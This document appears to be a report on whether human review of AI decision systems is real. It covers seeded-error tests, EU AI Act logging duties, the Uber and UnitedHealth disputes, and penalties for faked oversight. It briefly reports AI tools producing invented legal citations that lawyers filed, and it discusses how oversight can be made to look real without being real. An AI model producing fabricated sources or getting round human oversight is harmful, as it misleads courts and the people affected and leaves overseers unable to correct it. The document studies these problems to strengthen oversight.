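The agency should also repeat the test when the system improves, because reviewers who used to reduce total errors can start increasing them without changing how they work. If the developers cut the system's error rate from 5% to 1%, the reviewers would correct seven of the ten errors in 1,000 cases but add almost 30. The total would rise from 10 without review to about 33 with it. To reduce errors, reviewers would have to keep their false overrides below about 0.7%.

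Before it abandons review on those figures, the agency should count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately, since they do different amounts of harm.

### Why the override rate is not enough

An agency may prefer to skip the test and look at its override rate, which the software records automatically. Suppose three offices each process 1,000 applications and override 20 of them, or 2%:

| What reviewers do | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
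|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error by an accurate system | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch only the obvious errors | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Override files at random | 50 | 1 | 19 | 68 |

A manager who saw only the 2% override rate could not tell these offices apart. A minimum rate would not help, because the easiest way to meet it is to override a few sound recommendations.

A sudden change in the override rate is more useful. If overrides fell by half in a month when neither the system nor the applications had changed, the agency would have good reason to run a seeded test early.

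### What a seeded test can miss

Seeded errors can be too easy to spot. The simplest way to make one is to change the system's recommendation from "grant" to "refuse", but the rest of the file still supports "grant". Real errors usually come with a plausible reason. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 50% of subtle ones, and the system makes equal numbers of each. They would catch 70% of the system's errors overall, but 82% in a test where 80 of the 100 seeded errors are obvious.

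Using real errors makes the test more realistic, but the agency has found only some of its past errors. A test built from appeals, for example, would show little about how well reviewers notice wrongful grants.

Reviewers may also behave differently if they know about the test. Keeping it completely secret is difficult in an office of ten people, and they would have reason to resent it once they found out. The agency could instead tell them that the queue always contains some test files, without saying which ones. If knowing this makes reviewers more careful, a short test will overstate how well they normally work. A permanent programme largely avoids this problem because the extra care becomes part of normal work. Knowing about an evaluation also doesn't guarantee care. The coding testers in Anthropic's study knew they were in an evaluation, and most still approved a dangerous command.

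A permanent programme could also provide the feedback that Berger and colleagues found promising. After a reviewer finishes a seeded file, the agency can show her the right answer and what she overlooked. It should wait until her colleagues have finished the same file, or use each file only once.

The results are much less precise for individual reviewers than for the team. If 100 seeded errors are divided among ten reviewers, each reviewer sees about ten errors. If she catches seven, the 95% interval for her hit rate runs from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to justify a warning or a bonus. Differences between reviewers also make the team's result more uncertain than the usual interval suggests, because that interval treats all 100 attempts as independent.

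The most serious risk is to applicants. If the agency planted 100 errors in live claims and reviewers caught 70, it would have caused 30 wrong decisions. Planting the errors in copies of closed files avoids this, as long as the software blocks any letter or payment they would trigger. Reviewers may recognise a copy if the dates are old or they can't telephone the applicant, so the agency has to update the dates and supply prepared replies to likely questions. It could instead plant errors in live files and hold every affected decision until an assessor has checked it, but then applicants would wait longer for their money.

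Even a careful test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If the assessors wrongly count a disability allowance as income, as the system does, a reviewer who correctly leaves it out will appear to have made a false override. The agency's independent validator still has to find such mistakes, and should not see the assessors' answers beforehand.

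## Proving that oversight took place

Suppose an applicant contests a refusal eight months after receiving it. The agency's latest test with seeded errors may show that its reviewers catch 70% of wrong recommendations, but she wants to know whether anyone properly reviewed her case. The reviewer has handled about 16,000 files since then and won't remember it, so the agency can answer only from what it recorded at the time.

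An organization should be able to show, for each decision, who reviewed it, what the reviewer saw, how much time they had, and what they changed and why. It should also have the results of its tests of the oversight arrangement as a whole, and the records behind them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends checking how often people correct the system, how they handle exceptions, what training they have had, and what feedback they give about bias. Someone has to read a sample of the cases as well as the figures.

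The same work warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, since fear of the consequences may also keep people from complaining. The agency should be able to show that applicants can find and use the procedure, how long appeals take, how often they succeed, and whether a different person re-examines the file. If appeals keep revealing the same mistake, the agency has corrected individual decisions but not the cause of the mistake.

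### What the AI Act requires organisations to log

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The provider builds this capability. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. This duty falls on providers under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and on deployers under the European Commission's *Article 26*.

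Six months would be too short for the applicant above. If the agency deleted its logs on the first permitted day, it would have nothing to show her two months later. But six months is only a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. For benefit decisions, a sensible period would last at least until the deadlines for appeals and legal claims have passed. Data protection law also limits how long the agency may store information about applicants and staff.

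Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. The last requirement matches the two-person rule in Article 14. Article 12 has no equivalent list for benefit systems, so it does not expressly require the agency's logs to name the reviewer.

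An ordinary logging tool may not identify the person who checked an AI system's output. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what applications built on language models do. The work took about 32 person-hours over two days and let the developers trace errors that customers reported. But the logs identified only the customer's organisation, not the person who had checked the output. Recording that person's identity would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy.

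*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that logging and human oversight are separate duties under the Act. It also cites a standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit. For security-critical actions that an AI system initiates, the standard calls for a record of the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Such a record is better than a log that names only an organisation, but it does not show what the approver saw or whether she had any real chance to refuse.

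### Why a bare log can fall short

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure could recover the right answer from its contents.

Suppose the agency's log contains the entry "refusal approved, 14:11" on two different days. On Monday, the reviewer could have reversed the recommendation until the letter went out at 17:00. On Tuesday, a fault had disabled the override button. The entries are identical, so nobody can tell from them that she was able to intervene on Monday but not on Tuesday. A tamper-proof log wouldn't help, because it would only show that nobody had altered the entries afterwards.

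According to Janssen, the log lacks both labels that connect events to legal categories (such as "decision by a person with authority to refuse" instead of "button pressed") and the relations between events. To show that the reviewer could intervene, the record must establish that she had authority to refuse at 14:11 and enough time left to use it.

Janssen accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to keep records under Article 12, but such a log can't serve as evidence under Article 14 that effective oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors do not satisfy even Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between person and system, when someone exercises oversight, and who owns the final decision.

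The wording of Article 12 favours Janssen's reading. For one type of biometric system, it requires logs to include the names of the people who verify results, which suggests that the legislators did not mean to require them for every system. But logs must also help the deployer monitor the system's operation, which is hard if they leave out what people did with its recommendations. On either reading, the agency has good reason to keep the fuller record, because the GDPR already makes it important to know whether a person took part in a decision.

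Janssen's argument rests mostly on logic. A detailed record can still be false, and the argument does not cover fairness across many decisions. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three expert panels would judge the same cases. The first would see a bare log, the second a log with links between events, and the third a log with both links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, Janssen's criterion would be wrong or trivial. Janssen's report does not yet include results.

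Even a bare log can sometimes prove that nobody carried out a proper review. If one reviewer approved 100 refusals in under seven minutes, an inspector can conclude that she did not work through the documents. But if the approvals are spread over seven hours, the inspector cannot tell from the log whether she read every file or spent most of the day on something else.

### A record of one refused claim

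Suppose the agency's record of a refusal consists of this line:

> Application 4471. Recommendation: refuse. Human review: complete. Approved 14:11, 6 March 2028. User: Benefits Team.

Every word may be true. But ten people work in the team, and nothing in the entry shows which of them approved the refusal, or whether she opened a document first. A better record of the same refusal would look like this:

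| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed it? | Reviewer 7, trained in January on version 3.2 of the system. She may grant or refuse without a manager's permission. |
| What did the system recommend? | Version 3.2 recommended refusal because monthly income was £1,340 and the limit is £1,200. |
| What did she see? | The application, the February bank statement and three invoices. The recommendation stayed hidden until she had recorded her own answer. |
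| How long did she have? | She opened the file at 14:01, recorded her answer at 14:08 and made the final decision at 14:11. Her daily target was 60 files. |
| What did she change? | She reduced the income figure from £1,340 to £1,290. The refusal stands. |
| Why? | "The £50 on 11 February came from the applicant's own savings and is not income. The three invoices total £1,290." She wrote this herself. |
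| Could she still stop the decision? | Yes. The letter left at 17:00, and a system check confirmed that the override worked until then. |
| How did the arrangement perform in tests? | In January, reviewers using version 3.2 caught 70 of 100 seeded errors. Assessors found false overrides on 3% of correct recommendations. |

The recorded reason is the most persuasive entry, because anyone with the bank statement can check it. The list of documents and the ten minutes she spent show that she could have reviewed the file, but not that she paid attention. The agency should also record who wrote the reason, because it would be much weaker evidence of her own judgment if the software drafted it and she only clicked "accept".

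*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work shared between people and AI agents, covers much of the same information. When a person changes an agent's work, the record keeps the original, the changes, the result, the reviewer, her reasons and the time. An optional field shows whether she refined the decision or replaced it. Here she corrected the income but kept the refusal. An agency that counted this correction the same way as a reversed refusal could easily misread its override rate.

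The agency needs to record the reviewer's reasons when she agrees with the system as well as when she overrides it. Otherwise, most of its decisions will contain no evidence of her thinking. The answer she recorded before seeing the recommendation provides some of that evidence.

Spending 30 extra seconds on the record for each of the 1,000 daily files would add more than eight hours of work a day for the agency's reviewers. It would be better for the software to record times, versions and opened documents automatically, so that the reviewer types only her answer and the reason.

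### The rulings on ride-hailing drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide in two disputes how much human involvement was enough. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted information about the systems that made decisions about them. In the Uber case on account closures, these decisions included deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions covered by Article 22. The drivers' right to that information therefore depended partly on whether Uber's staff had really taken part in the decisions. Uber argued that there was a human in the loop, but the court found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets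 to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Uber had wrongly rejected the requests of three of the four drivers. The court did not find enough to show that Uber had wrongly rejected the fourth driver's request. The breach concerned the right to information, so the finding that human review was symbolic gave the three drivers a claim to an explanation but did not show that they were innocent of fraud. Eurofound also records another ruling against Uber in October 2023.

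According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the Ola drivers asked about the company's "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how it allocated rides. The court had to decide whether such decisions affected drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. Across the two companies' cases, it treated several processes as automated decisions, including allocating rides and calculating fraud scores. Few companies would ask a person to approve every ride, so the rulings apply to much more than decisions that resemble dismissals.

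The benefits agency could be in Uber's position if it had only the one-line record above. It could say that somebody reviewed the claim, but it would have little evidence to show a court what the reviewer did. A policy that gives reviewers authority would help only if the agency could also show that they used it.

Data protection authorities apply a similar test, as the ICO did with the hiring managers who only glanced at low-scoring candidates. That was in guidance, which is a useful warning to other employers but not a penalty against a named company. After *SCHUFA*, a company may still be covered by the rules if it leaves the final step to another organisation.

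### Allegations against UnitedHealth

One of the main U.S. disputes over algorithm-led refusals began in November 2023, when policyholders sued the health insurer UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth, a company it had acquired. They allege the companies used a program called nH Predict to deny coverage for medical care in breach of their insurance agreements. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes these claims as allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

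UnitedHealth disputes the main allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, said nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The central factual question is whether the companies used the tool in place of the physicians who were supposed to make those decisions.

The judge in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let claims based on the terms of the insurance plans continue, according to Midpage's case summary. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the companies broke their promises to customers, rather than a general law on human oversight. An organisation that advertises human review may create a duty to provide it even where no AI law requires it, but one that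 promises nothing may escape such a claim.

UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, to cover only whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over a much wider range of documents, some going back to January 2017. Becker’s, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, reports that these include:

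- policies on claims for care after a hospital stay;
- documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict;
- performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors;
- records of the company's internal AI review board and the names of its members;
- names and contact details of the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

The pay records matter because a reviewer can have full formal authority and still lose her bonus for using it. If the benefits agency logged every document its reviewer opened but also rewarded her for agreeing with the system, the logs would make her seem freer to disagree than she was. The nine-year span also shows why an organisation facing litigation may need to keep logs for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

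In August 2026, the case was still some way from trial. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on class certification to September. Class certification would let them sue on behalf of a wider group of policyholders. On 10 August, UnitedHealth said in its *Notice of Hearing on Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) that it would ask to change its answer to the complaint. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the company was raising a new defence only weeks before the expert evidence was due. They also restated their theory that customers had paid for a claims-review service they did not receive.

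### Why invented citations are easier to punish

Courts have acted much faster against lawyers who file citations invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the resulting filing, which cited cases that did not exist. The lawyers continued to defend the invented cases after the other side and the court questioned them. In June 2023, a federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI tools, but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

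The High Court of England and Wales dealt with a similar failure in 2025, in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Of the 45 authorities cited in the case, 18 did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court referred the solicitor to his professional regulator. He could not pass the duty to his client, just as the lawyer who signed the New York filing could not pass it to the colleague who had used ChatGPT.

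The courts could reach these findings without reconstructing how the lawyers worked. Someone had signed or submitted each filing and was responsible for checking it. Anyone with access to a legal database could look for the cases, and the opposing lawyer had every reason to do so. If a case did not exist, the court did not need to ask how long the lawyer had spent on it or whether the research tool had displayed a suitable warning.

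The benefits reviewer's situation differs on almost every point. Her name might not appear in the log. The file is confidential, and the applicant might not know which document led to the refusal. If the reason given is "insufficient evidence of income", two competent reviewers might disagree about whether it is correct, so proving the decision wrong would not prove that she failed to review it.

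In the lawyers' cases, poor oversight is also harder to prove when the citation is real. If an AI tool summarises a genuine judgment badly, checking that the case exists won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to read the judgment, and lawyers may disagree about what it means. Sanctions for invented citations are therefore good evidence that courts can enforce a simple duty to verify, but weak evidence that they can enforce careful review in general.

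The agency can still copy part of what makes the lawyers' duty enforceable. It could make one named reviewer responsible for each refusal and have the reviewer state in the refusal letter which document and figure she relied on. If the letter lists three invoices totalling £1,290, the applicant can check the sum and may point out that one invoice was never paid, a fact missing from the file that the system and the reviewer used.

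### Fines under the AI Act and the GDPR

Once the high-risk duties apply, providers and deployers can be fined for failures of logging or human oversight. Article 99 of the AI Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the lower cap to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but are not yet large.

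With a turnover of €100 million, the software company would face a maximum fine of €3 million if it counts as a small mid-cap and €15 million if it doesn't. The benefits agency might face no fine, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. It would still have the duties, and an authority could order it to correct a breach or stop using the system.

The EU's AI Office supervises some AI systems directly. The amending regulation lets it impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to answer a formal request for information or submit to an inspection. These can reach 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company under that supervision risks these penalties if it withholds its logs from an investigation.

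*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that if anything settles whether human oversight is real before the high-risk duties begin in late 2027, it will have to be contracts. Contracts do matter, as the UnitedHealth case suggests, but the paper gives too little weight to the GDPR, under which the Amsterdam court examined Uber's human review years before those duties begin. Breaching Article 22 of the GDPR can already lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although here too member states can limit fines on public bodies.

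### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive adds another risk for providers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

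She still has to prove the defect, her damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside someone else's software. Bauer notes that the directive helps her by imposing duties to disclose evidence and by creating rebuttable presumptions, under which the court assumes a fact unless the defendant disproves it.

If the tool that looks for bleeding in head scans misses a bleed and the patient suffers brain damage, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court presumes that the tool was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, or if the patient shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be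 able to oversee the tool, and once that duty applies, failing to meet it could count as such a breach.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely. The manufacturer can respond with its own evidence. Records showing that the tool displayed a clear warning and that the radiologist had enough time to act on it may help rebut the claim. Without such records, the manufacturer may struggle to rebut it even if the tool worked properly.

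The directive mainly concerns manufacturers, so a hospital that only uses the tool would usually be liable for its radiologist's mistakes under other national rules. The directive also would not help most benefits applicants, because it covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and certain damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. An applicant who lost her rent money because of a wrongful refusal would have to rely on an appeal, data protection law or another national remedy.

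## Whether oversight duties can be enforced

Fines and damages give organisations a reason to oversee their AI systems properly only if somebody can show when they have failed to. A more basic problem is that people may be unable to do what the rules ask. If a duty is impossible, a regulator who enforced it strictly would punish organisations for something they could not help, and one who enforced it loosely would approve systems that nobody really controls. The disputed duties all concern human oversight, since none of these laws requires mutual validation.

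### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for human involvement to be meaningful. Green's argument against them can be set out like this:

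1. Governments allow algorithms to influence serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The condition still reassures officials and the public, who then examine the algorithm less closely.
4. Therefore, these policies legitimise flawed algorithms without making them safe.

Evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from practice as well as experiments. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake by often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

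Green thinks better training can't fully solve this. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct its predictions, which can be harder than making predictions on their own.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), human oversight reassured the Wisconsin Supreme Court but did not resolve its concerns about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use the scores unless they sometimes change sentences, and if they do, the court needed to ask whether they were good enough to do so.

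The best reply to Green is that "cannot" is too strong. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that better design might improve oversight further. Most experiments since then support Green's pessimism about the average case, but a poor average doesn't show that every oversight arrangement fails.

The claim that human oversight reduces scrutiny of AI systems has less support than the claim that people oversee them badly. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. This shows officials using oversight to defend a system, but not that the defence satisfied their critics.

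A more modest conclusion still holds, that nobody should assume oversight works and an agency that relies on it should have to prove it does. That is enough to support Green's alternative. Green also points out that some uses of algorithms would be unjust even if every output were accurate. Better reviewers could not fix that problem and would only make such a system harder to oppose.

### Institutional oversight

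Green's alternative is institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm and win public approval before using it. The agency starts with a written report. It first has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as police facial recognition, which Green would ban outright. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, transparent testing supports trust in the algorithm:

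| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

The benefits agency would probably have to divide its task. A well-tested system could add up payslips because that takes little discretion, but judging whether a trader has a credible explanation for missing invoices takes a lot.

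If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency needs evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency should also plan how to monitor the arrangement after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The public or an elected body then reviews the report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses the published report at an open meeting and approves or rejects the proposal. National agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded.

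A duty to obtain approval is much easier to enforce than a duty to exercise judgement, because an inspector only has to ask to see the approval. It also holds the people who chose the system accountable for that choice. The quality of the evidence is harder to check. A council could accept a weak experiment because it wants to save money, and benefits applicants rarely have much political influence. The software company might also replace the approved version a month later. Green's procedure would therefore need a rule on which changes require fresh approval, and private companies would need some other body to approve their plans.

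### Whether "effective" is too vague to breach

An authority can enforce a duty only if it can tell a breach from compliance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it does not say how to measure effectiveness, and the European standard that might do so is unfinished. One objection is that, without an agreed measure, nobody can prove a breach except in gross cases.

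Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify two difficulties with enforcement. The Act requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a state of mind. Showing that automation bias affected a decision also requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, and people may disagree about that.

Their example is a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer might still consider the result fair. The provider's threshold also doesn't determine whether the result is legal, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context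 than on statistics.

Courts already apply broad standards such as "reasonable care", and criminal courts regularly decide what someone intended. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the word "effectively" requires a provider to do more than put a warning about automation bias in the manual. The provider has to assess whether its measures actually made reviewers aware of the bias, because otherwise the requirement of effectiveness would be meaningless.

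A regulator could make the standard precise enough to enforce by setting a performance test, such as requiring reviewers to catch at least 60 of 100 seeded errors. A team that catches 70% of errors on average would pass about 99% of the time, while a team that catches 50% would pass about 3% of the time.

The test would also need a limit on false overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a law aimed only at automation bias may encourage providers to design systems that make people reject too many outputs. The extra mistakes would then harm the employer and the people affected.

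The vagueness is therefore partly a choice. Where experienced assessors can establish the right answer, as with most benefit claims, a regulator could set and defend a pass mark. It would have to say openly how many errors it would accept, which Article 14 does not do. A pass mark would not resolve the hiring example, because the parties disagree about what counts as an error.

### What an inspector can see

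Even a precise duty may be hard to inspect. Bauer points out that Article 14 is about a capability, while an inspector mostly sees procedure. The argument has this structure:

1. Oversight is effective only if reviewers can recognise wrong outputs and correct them.
2. An inspector can see that the agency appointed reviewers, trained them and recorded their approvals.
3. All of this can be true of reviewers who never exercise judgement.
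4. Therefore, an inspector who relies on these records cannot tell effective oversight from its appearance.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely be enough to show automation bias, and that recreating the original conditions as an experiment would probably be too expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the information that reviewers received and check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention. An expert could tell a court that the conditions made automation bias likely, but not what a reviewer was thinking when making a particular decision.

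The argument is weaker when applied to a whole office, because an inspector doesn't have to rely on the agency's records. She could place five wrong refusals in the queue without warning, using copies of closed files. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, as the agency claims, and their misses are independent, they have about one chance in 400 of missing all five (0.3⁵). Missing all five would be strong evidence against the agency's claim. Five files are enough to expose reviewers who approve everything, though measuring the share of errors reviewers catch precisely would take far more.

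Such a test would require the agency to give inspectors access to its live workflow, and someone might warn the staff. It would also show only how the office performed that day.

### Using a contract instead of an inspection

A buyer who can't see whether a supplier has capable reviewers might ask it to promise compensation if they fail. Suppose the benefits agency hires a contractor to check its system's recommendations. A large promise costs a contractor with good reviewers little, because it rarely has to pay, but is expensive for one that only pretends to review. A contractor's willingness to make the promise is therefore some evidence that its reviewers are capable.

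The contractor has to promise to pay more than a failure costs the agency, because the agency can't prove every failure. If a failure costs £1,000 and the agency can prove 60% of failures, a promise of £1,000 recovers only £600 on average. The contractor would have to promise about £1,667 (£1,000 ÷ 0.6) to cover the loss. If the contractor checks the work with software built on the same model as the agency's system, the two may make the same mistakes. Failures would then be harder to prove, and the contractor would have to promise more.

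Courts may refuse to enforce such a large payment. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts have asked whether a penalty clause is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer's preprint, a mathematical model of such clauses, treats people's ability to step in when AI fails as a possible legitimate interest. The model is circular by design, because courts recognise the interest only if promises of large payments can show which suppliers are capable, and the promises can do that only if people expect courts to enforce them.

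In the model, let *m* be the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough. With the values chosen for England, the expected multiple moves towards:

1 + 3*F*(*m*)

If people expect courts to enforce payment of twice the loss, that amount is enough in about 46% of cases. The formula then gives a new expectation of 1 + 3 × 0.46 = 2.38 times the loss, and expectations keep rising until they reach four times the loss. Below a turning point of about 1.77, they fall to one, which is ordinary compensation. If insurers withdrew and suppliers could cover only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations would drop below the turning point and would not recover even after the insurers returned.

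These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Parties write the largest penalty that a court might allow.
- A court either enforces the whole penalty or reduces it to ordinary compensation.
- A court recognises the interest only where the expected multiple is large enough to distinguish capable suppliers.
- Some failures are always impossible to prove.

Bauer calibrated the model's values from legal sources and earlier theoretical work rather than from contract data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. A computer check of part of the mathematics confirms that certain conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that courts behave this way. The model covers penalties in contracts and does not predict how regulators will use their fines. Bauer discloses running a compliance firm.

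This single preprint is weak evidence that penalty clauses will fail, but it suggests that making oversight one of the contract's main obligations, instead of leaving it to a penalty, is a sensible precaution. For example, the agency could pay the contractor's full monthly fee only if its reviewers passed a seeded-error test.

### Why pretending is cheaper

Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for descriptions of human involvement that make an AI system look better than it is. They say a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, gave companies a reason to mention a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person did, because it excluded systems in which a person played a role.

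The benefits agency's figures show why pretending to review decisions is tempting, though Wilson and colleagues do not compare costs themselves. Replacing six-minute reviews with four-second approvals would save almost 99 hours a day. If reviewers cost £25 an hour, that is nearly £2,500 a day, or about £618,000 over 250 working days. An organisation that cares only about money will pretend if the expected penalty is smaller than that saving. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed about £12.4 million if the chance of being caught each year were 5%, or £1.24 million if it were 50%.

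This calculation leaves out some costs of pretending to provide oversight, such as wrong payments and claims from customers who were promised a review. Raising the chance of detection seems to be the best response, because in this calculation a tenfold increase has the same effect as multiplying the fine by ten. Unannounced tests with a few deliberately planted errors are a cheap way to do this. Detection matters even more for public bodies exempt from fines, because the main threat to them is an order to stop using the system.

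A regulator could also make it riskier to advertise human review by requiring organisations that do so to publish how many deliberately planted errors their reviewers catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly reject. Organisations that do not publish these figures could still use AI where the law allows it, but could not advertise human review.

Someone outside the organisation would have to check the published figures. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) warns that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than having no overseers, because they create a false sense of legitimacy. The paper calls for governance built on "institutionalised distrust", which Laux has applied to AI oversight.

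The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections and independent courts make it safer to trust officials because these safeguards do not depend on officials being honest or capable. Similarly, an agency should not assume that its reviewers are careful or its auditors impartial. It should have to justify its oversight arrangement, publish how well it works, and let others challenge the results.

Outside auditors also need oversight, because an auditor whom the agency chooses and pays has a reason to keep the agency happy. Changing auditors every few years weakens that incentive, but it also replaces people who have learned how the system works. An auditor who reads only policies and training certificates has the same problem as an inspector who reads only the agency's records, so the contract should let the auditor place test files and re-examine a sample of approvals.

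### Who takes the blame

Suppose an authority does discover poor oversight. It may still punish the wrong person:

1. Oversight rules place a particular reviewer close to each decision.
2. Other people design the system, set her workload and choose to use the system at all.
3. After a serious mistake, employers and investigators tend to blame the person closest to it.
4. Therefore, enforcement may punish the person with the least control and leave the cause in place.

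Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the organisation or the technology. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

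The driver had some control, since she could have watched the road. That is consistent with Htin's argument that the company should have planned for inattention, because people predictably lose attention when they have to watch a system that nearly always works.

A case in Detroit fits the argument better. Police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer were disciplined. Yet Green notes that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the department's leaders gave them such an unreliable tool.

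This argument gives good reason to move the duty but little reason to abolish it. The AI Act already places its duties on providers and deployers, not on individual reviewers, although an employer can still discipline a reviewer for a fault the employer caused. Htin would use negligence law to make the organisations responsible. Deployers would have to design the work so that people can do it, and train them for failures as well as normal use. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. Both would have to monitor systems after release and report failures.

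To decide what care is reasonable, Htin relies on the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose it would cost the agency £50,000 a year to hide each recommendation until the reviewer has reached her own answer. If this would prevent 200 wrongful refusals a year, with an average loss of £600, the expected loss avoided is £120,000, and the agency would be negligent to leave the precaution out. If the average loss were only £200, the total would be £40,000 and leaving it out would not be negligent. The formula depends on how many errors a precaution would prevent, and few organisations know that number. Htin hopes that compulsory reports of AI failures would supply such figures.

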